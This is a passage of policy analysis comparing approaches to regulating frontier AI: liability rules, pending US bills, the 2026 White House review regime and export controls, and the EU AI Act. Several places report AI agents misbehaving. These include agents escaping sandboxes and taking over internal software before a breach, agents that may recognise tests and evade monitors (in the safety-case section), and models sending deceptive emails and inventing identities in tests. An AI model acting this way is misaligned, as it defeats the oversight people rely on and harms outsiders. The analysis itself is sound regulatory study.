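Companies also have more than two options. Suppose the company in the example could make its agent ask a person before every irreversible step. Some customers would find this annoying, so profit would fall to $9 billion, but the chance of the $500 billion disaster would fall to 0.2 percent. This supervised agent would be worth $8 billion to society after subtracting expected harm, more than either the tool or the original agent. Under strict liability, the company would prefer the supervised agent to the original if it could pay more than $125 billion in damages, whereas it would prefer the tool to the original only if it could pay more than $400 billion.

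Graded liability would make the supervised version a little more attractive. If human approval were enough to qualify that version for a safe harbor, the company would choose it once the company could pay slightly more than $100 billion. But under Aguirre's definition, a system still has strong autonomy if somebody can easily make it work without oversight. A developer that wanted the safe harbor would therefore have to make the approvals hard for customers to switch off.

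## Bills that would require approval before release

A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe may build a dangerous agent under any liability rule, so some lawmakers want the government to check a model before the public can use it. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short licensing framework. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition.

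Two years later the same senators introduced a more cautious bill. Most of the proposals that followed also stop short of a license.

### A compulsory testing program

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any AI system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

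Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new evaluation program at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over whatever the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and deploying includes publishing the weights as well as selling access. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, which the largest developers could afford, but the bill sets no upper limit on the fine.

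The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as real adversaries, and send the developer a report on the risks it found. No clause lets the department refuse a model because of the results, so a developer that had taken part and answered every request could immediately release a model that did badly on every test.

The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

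The department might still be able to hold up a release in practice, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no clear limit on requests for material. Officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more and argue that the developer had not yet complied. American drug law once allowed similar delays. In 1960 a new drug could go on sale 60 days after its maker applied unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, until doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey was right, but an explicit veto with a standard and a right of appeal is better than one that depends on a stubborn official.

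*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, supports the bill but criticizes the lack of required disclosure before training or internal use. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could arguably ask questions then, but the company would not have to announce the run. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so the bar on deployment would not have applied to it.

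Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing "rogue AI agent swarms", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Licenses for auditors

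The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would license the people who check AI developers. It too starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Its duties then increase with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
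- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough.

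To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would report at least every six months and cover models the developer uses only internally. The auditor could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for a provisional order. Under Aguirre's pre-approval tier, by contrast, the developer has to prove its case before it can go ahead with the model. The bill would also make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the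 president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The duty to report incidents might have mattered more than the emergency power in July 2026. Losing control of a frontier model must be reported even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's responders found on July 5 that agents had taken over internal software. If the models were above the compute threshold, a report would have been due around July 8, before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The signs from late May might have required a report earlier. An emergency order would have been harder to justify because it depends on a catastrophic risk, which must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property.

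After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for AI containment language in the FRONTIER Act and for a September committee session to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Early access, a power to block, and a waiting period

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to register each frontier model and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency (NSA) a copy of its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It notes that the bill does not cover what happens if the NSA needs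 more than 21 days. Presumably the developer could release the model anyway.

Warner's bill uses capability as its trigger, covering any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would determine which capabilities qualify. This trigger could cover the expert virology program from the earlier sections, which is narrow and might need little computing power. But a developer would have to judge whether its model qualifies before the government has seen it. A developer that failed to give the government access would get a week's notice, during which it could withdraw the model and comply, before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

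Senate leaders have discussed going further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The draft would cover the most advanced models and override some state laws on the same risks.

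The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee session on the bill would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October. After Democratic gains in November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight, but that could mean investigations of AI companies without any new law.

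In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan focuses more than the other proposals on what happens before release, but he opposes a general pause.

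| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty before release | Power to stop a model | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Take part in federal testing | None based on test results | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, for general models, with extra duties for larger companies | Safety report; registration for large developers; licensed auditor for very large ones | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
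| Secure AI Act | Dangerous capabilities | NSA access for 21 days, and registration | None based on test results | In a Senate committee since July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, with court review | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier development | Risk assessment and outside testing | Federal government, over training | Published in November 2026 |

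### Autonomy without a tier

None of the three published bills sets heavier duties for autonomous systems. S. 2938 includes autonomy in its definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can work alone for long stretches, match people across most fields, and potentially change itself to escape control, as well as AI that somebody could "easily" modify to do these things. This is close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but the definition only guides the department's research. The department would also have to study "autonomous decisionmaking" for its plan, so a later law could use autonomy as a trigger.

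The FRONTIER Act uses autonomy to help define which disasters count as catastrophic. These include a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and harm from a model that evades control. Neither Warner's bill nor Rozen's account of the Senate draft mentions autonomy in the trigger. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to a duty based on autonomy, because models that help build their successors often work as agents, though a researcher could also direct each step.

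If the general chat model and the coding agent run on the same underlying model, both bills with a compute threshold would apply the same duties to them. These bills give a company a reason to keep training below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but no reason to sell the tool instead of the agent. The FRONTIER Act would make this incentive hard to fix, because it allows the Commerce Department to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

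### How a safety case works

An authority that could refuse a model would need something to judge, and Aguirre proposes a safety case, which industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already use. A safety case starts with the claim that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer splits that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and keeps splitting until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence may be test results, design documents or records from earlier use.

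A reviewer then checks the evidence and the logic, looking for reasons the argument could be wrong, which its writer has little incentive to do. Even if each piece of evidence is sound, the smaller claims might leave a gap, such as a danger that nobody listed. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the serious dangers in its design.

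For the coding agent, suppose customers run 100,000 day-long jobs every day. The developer might make this top claim: fewer than one job in 100 million causes serious damage to outsiders. That would mean about one serious accident every three years. The claim could rest on four smaller ones:

- **The agent rarely tries to leave its job.** It attempts something outside its permissions in fewer than one job in 10,000. The evidence is a large set of trial jobs, including some with planted passwords and impossible tasks.
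- **The sandbox usually holds.** At most one attempt in 100 succeeds. The evidence is the sandbox's design and the results of hiring skilled hackers to break out of it.
- **A monitor usually catches the rest.** It misses at most one escape in 100. The evidence comes from staged escapes, with records of how quickly the monitor and the staff reacted.
- **Customers cannot remove these protections.** The evidence is the product's technical locks and an audit of how customers have set up earlier versions.

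If the failures are independent, the chance of a serious accident is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 100 million. Splitting the claim this way makes testing more practical. If an agent has a chance *p* of failing on each job, the chance that it completes *n* jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support the top claim directly with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 300 million trial jobs without an accident. To support the first of the smaller claims, the developer would need only about 30,000 trial jobs without an attempt to leave.

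The claim that the agent rarely tries to leave is nevertheless the hardest to support today. A developer can run 30,000 trials, but they prove little unless the agent behaves as it would in real work. The agent may recognize a test and behave better, or the testers may fail to imagine the situation that would prompt an attempt. OpenAI's staff traced their agents' escapes to tasks that should have been impossible inside the sandbox. A developer that had tested only solvable tasks might have recorded no attempts.

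The developer could drop this claim and assume that the agent tries to escape on every job. The sandbox and the monitor would then have to fail together less than once in 100 million jobs, and nobody can show that for software with undiscovered flaws. The failures may also not be independent, because an agent capable of breaking out of the sandbox may be able to avoid the monitor too. If every agent that broke out also avoided the monitor, the accident rate would rise to one in a million jobs, or one serious accident every ten days.

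### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Critics had suspected the same of Altman's proposal in 2023. A large company can hire lawyers and testers for a license application, while a new rival may run out of money before it gets a license. In nuclear power, for example, the American company NuScale spent over $500 million to develop its small reactor design and prepare the application for federal certification.

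The current bills mostly avoid burdening small companies. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with billions in revenue. Requiring a license for every capable agent would burden small companies much more, especially if an agent needed a new license after each update.

Large companies could also gain influence over the reviewers. Warner's board would include experts who work with AI developers, though they could not vote on matters that directly benefit them or their employers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its own auditor, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, but injured people could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious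 physical injury. Having the Commerce Department assign auditors to companies would be safer.

### Can the government review these models?

Few officials know how to test a frontier model, and AI companies can pay people with that skill far more than the government can. But S. 2938 would give the Energy Department only 90 days to set up its program. Cantwell wants the national laboratories to do the testing. The laboratories already employ nuclear weapons experts and have secure facilities, so they are well placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a bomb. They have less of an advantage in judging whether a coding agent will stay on task.

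Private auditors would reduce officials' work, but officials would still need the expertise to judge whether each auditor's methods are adequate. Fees could pay for that expertise. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. The FRONTIER Act charges developers only enough to cover the cost of registration, so Congress would need to fund the harder work separately or expand the fee to cover it.

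### The cost of waiting

Developers now release new models every few months, so a model that spent a year in review would be out of date by the time it was approved. NuScale's reactor design took about six years from application to final certification. Delay would also hurt users, for example if the model could find and fix security flaws. Even Warner's 21-day wait would matter to a company whose rival was about to release a similar model, although the rival would have to wait too.

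A deadline helps, but lawmakers also have to decide what happens when it passes. Under the 1938 drug law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. Congress reversed this in 1962, after thalidomide, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Warner's bill resembles the older law, except that the NSA could not object. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to allow the release of most models when the deadline passes and require explicit approval only for those that had shown a specific danger in testing.

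### Tests that cannot prove safety

A license may give the public false confidence if no test can show that an agent is safe, but drug approval doesn't depend on proof of safety either. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks, and clinical trials with a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Under the FRONTIER Act's similar standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

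This reply works for harms that build up gradually, such as deleted files, because a regulator can see the first cases and restrict the agent. It does not work if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators also cannot wait for meltdowns to learn which reactors are unsafe, so they rely on engineers' calculations of how pumps, valves and backup systems could fail. AI developers have no equivalent calculation for an agent, because nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation.

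An authority that required a guarantee before release, as Aguirre's strictest tier does, would therefore have to refuse the coding agent. A legislature that wanted to keep such agents on the market could instead license them for limited settings, such as servers that hold no outside passwords, and expand the licenses as evidence from real use accumulated.

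## American review of frontier models in 2026: licensing in practice

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models anyway in 2026. In June it also took two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks. The administration describes its reviews as voluntary, while critics on the left and right call them licensing under another name.

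### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, through a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar program, Daybreak. At that point Anthropic and OpenAI alone chose their partners, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

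In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). President Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21 but did not sign it then because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He signed a revised version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR called the revision a minor win for the industry because it cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30 (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

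Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would use the benchmark to decide which models are covered. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

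### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had built Fable to bring Mythos's abilities to the public. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

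The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it four days later. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these weaknesses minor and also present in other developers' models (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

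The letter required Anthropic to get a license for each model before "exporting" it. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot fits this rule, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a rival model on enough of those answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But the rules exempt compiled software from this kind of domestic "export", even though an engineer can, with much effort, work out its source code. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter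 covered foreigners from every country.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. "A license is no longer required," he wrote (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

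On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

### How a review works

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and presented it to selected companies on August 4, but did not publish the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret as of mid-October, so outsiders know it only from the June order and from people who attended the meetings.

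According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. One person told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop* (2026), September 9).

Suppose the developer of the test coding agent has a new closed model nearly ready for sale. The developer can ask the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA director decides after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is classified, the developer may not know in advance what result would make the model covered.

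Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Officials want a version as close to the finished product as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. Employees' access is also limited, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes to include the developer's own staff. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

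The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines. It also gives officials no power to stop a model they object to, and no procedure for settling a disagreement. Officials can ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or the Commerce Department can try export controls again.

### The White House Accord

The administration added a second set of promises after the Hugging Face breach and other security failures. On September 29, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signers promised four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal monitoring team, outside audits and supervision by an independent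 board committee.

The White House announced the accord's first dates on December 3. Each company agreed to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

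The accord doesn't require companies to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. It mostly covers how companies supervise themselves, while the August framework covers the government's access to a model before release. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### The case that this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government now sets the standard a model has to meet, helps choose who gets it early, and in practice decides when everyone else gets it. His main evidence is the order of events in June. The Commerce Department shut down the best models of OpenAI's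 closest rival, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch. Conner thinks every developer will have noticed.

Some conservatives agree that the review amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were making the same comparison by late June.

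The administration bases its reply on section 3(c) and the word "voluntary". A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not provide approvals for companies' releases.

The export controls do not legally contradict section 3(c), although Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. Section 3(c) only limits how people may read its own section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate export law. For the same reasons, the clause gives developers very little protection.

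The evidence of pressure is strong for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch. It is weaker for the reviews in general, because Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May, before the government had used export controls against any model. The June letter also does not show what happens to a company that refuses a review, because the framework did not exist yet and the reported reason for the letter was a security weakness.

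A license normally involves a legal duty to get permission, published criteria, reasons for a refusal, and a way to appeal.

| Feature | Export controls, June 12 to 30 | Review under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, though on a disputed legal basis | None |
| Published criteria | None | None; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Reasons | None in public | None required |
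| Appeal | Possible in principle, but difficult | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

Companies had little practical recourse in court against the export controls. The 2018 export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to make a harder argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

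For 18 days, the government did require a license, at least for foreign users. The reviews since then are more like requests that a developer would be unwise to refuse. They can delay a product as a license requirement would, but developers have no legal duty to comply, so the public isn't protected from a developer that ignores them. Developers also get no reasons or appeals to protect them from unfair treatment. A "green light" gives a developer less assurance than a license, because nothing in the order stops officials from changing their minds the following week.

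Conner does not object in principle to government power over dangerous models, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Anthropic took a similar position in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Leading companies have also proposed an industry body that would set safety standards, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies.

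### Hacking ability as the trigger

The June order uses one trigger, a model's cyber capability. The August framework reportedly adds general capability, since a covered model must be state-of-the-art, and widens the risks covered from hacking to national security. As far as the order and press reports show, neither mentions training compute or makes autonomy a separate condition. The order mentions AI agents only once, when it directs prosecutors to pursue criminals who use them to break into computers.

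Autonomy probably affects the outcome anyway. The administration changed its policy because models such as Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws autonomously, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Breaking into a computer takes many steps, so a model that needs a person's help with each one should do worse on a realistic benchmark. Reviewers also have to worry about autonomy. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in its cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, including inventing identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

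The December commitments come closer to regulating autonomy directly. The companies' controls are supposed to keep models from reaching "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the signers accepted this duty for their models in general, and it does not place some models in a higher tier.

The general chat model and the coding agent would therefore get the same review if they ran on the same underlying model. The protein predictor and the driverless taxi would get no review. The expert virology program would fall outside the June order because it cannot hack, though officials might call it a national security risk under the August framework. Its developer could still stay outside that framework by publishing the weights, even though this would be one of the most dangerous things anyone could do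 with the program.

### Speed, discretion and the lower tier

The export controls took Anthropic's models offline the same day, whereas a new statute would have taken months or years and a lawsuit would have had to wait until someone was injured. That speed would be valuable if someone were about to use a model to attack a power grid, but it also meant that an unpublished letter stopped millions of harmless uses overnight.

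The letter also raised suspicions because its target, Anthropic, was already fighting the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". Just Security could not see why Commerce had singled out one company if other models had similar weaknesses. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce was responding to a real emergency or acting on a grudge. Control over early access also makes favoritism possible. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party's national committee a powerful new model before an election and refusing it to the other party.

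Less capable systems were almost entirely unaffected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June shutdown, and the August framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced models. The government has arrived at a rough two-tier system, with heavy oversight for a handful of models and almost none for the rest.

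Open models are the exception to this grading, because they avoid review however capable they are. Nolan points out that the review therefore does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and are close to the American frontier. American developers of open models are not sure they benefit from avoiding review. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and most of these developers were not invited to see the rules (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

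A developer that wants to avoid review can stay somewhat behind the leaders or publish its model's weights. Making its product less autonomous would help only if it also made the underlying model worse at hacking.

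## How the EU AI Act and American state laws sort the same systems

The White House review covers models that officials choose by unpublished criteria. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois publish their criteria in statutes. The EU sorts AI systems by use, and general-purpose models mainly by training compute. The three states use training compute and the developer's revenue. None of these laws has a tier that depends on autonomy alone, and they often apply their heaviest rules to different systems than Aguirre proposes.

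### The EU's two ladders

The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds whatever else people need to use it, such as an interface. Lawmakers first planned rules only for systems and added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes four tiers for systems:

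- Prohibited practices include some kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, detecting employees' emotions at work. Amendments in 2026 added systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- High-risk systems include those for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III), and those that serve as safety components of regulated products (Annex I). Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.
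- Some systems only have transparency duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are not talking to a human, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must label it.
- All other systems are free of requirements. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put 85 percent of AI systems in this group.

Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, so even the high-risk tier is usually not a license.

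The second ladder is for general-purpose models. All providers of these models have basic duties, such as giving technical information to companies that build on them. The higher tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways into it. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

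A voluntary code of practice explains what developers in the higher tier should do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists four dangers that every such developer should assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk must restrict the model or keep it off the market. But the developer itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, whereas Aguirre's RT-2 and RT-3 developers need an authority's approval.

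The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The main dates are now:

- February 2, 2025: the original prohibitions
- August 2, 2025: duties for general-purpose models, with two more years for models already on the market
- August 2, 2026: most transparency duties
- December 2, 2026: the new prohibitions on sexual images, and the deadline for older systems to mark AI-generated content
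- December 2, 2027: duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III
- August 2, 2028: duties for high-risk AI in the products covered by Annex I

A high-risk system that reaches the market before its duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it by November 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design.

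### Where autonomy enters the EU rules

Autonomy first appears in the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. Both the chat model and the coding agent meet this definition, so it does not separate them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and follow the ordinary rules for systems and models.

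The 2026 amendments added the words "Agentic AI" to the law, in a list of technology codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. A body must now show that it is competent to assess agents before assessing them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes this as a sign that lawmakers see agents as a distinct class, but the code gives an agent's developer no extra duties.

Within the high-risk tier, autonomy affects how much human oversight a system needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

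These requirements are hard to meet for an agent because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it may act too fast for a person to follow, and some of its actions cannot be undone. If an engineer stops the coding agent halfway through moving the billing records, for example, some customers may be in both databases and others in neither. The provider must build in or specify ways to oversee the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the business using it to put complex measures in place. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If regulators agree, Article 14 and the related requirements will effectively ban such agents from hiring, lending and the other listed uses.

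Autonomy can move a model into a higher tier only through Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. The text published by the Future of Life Institute requires the Commission to consider the model's size, data, training compute, inputs and outputs, test results, and number of users. The test results include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The model's market impact counts as high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

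The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such a designation, so it could designate a small model that works unusually well as an agent. But it has to decide each case individually, so a developer cannot know in advance how much autonomy would lead to designation.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes too far when it objects to the whole idea of levels on the grounds that an agent's autonomy is not "a slider". An agent that asks for approval before every payment is less autonomous than one that asks only above $500, and a regulator can check which one a company sells. The paper's criticism of the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" is stronger, because an agent chooses its own steps toward a goal and may do things that its provider never listed.

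### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6.

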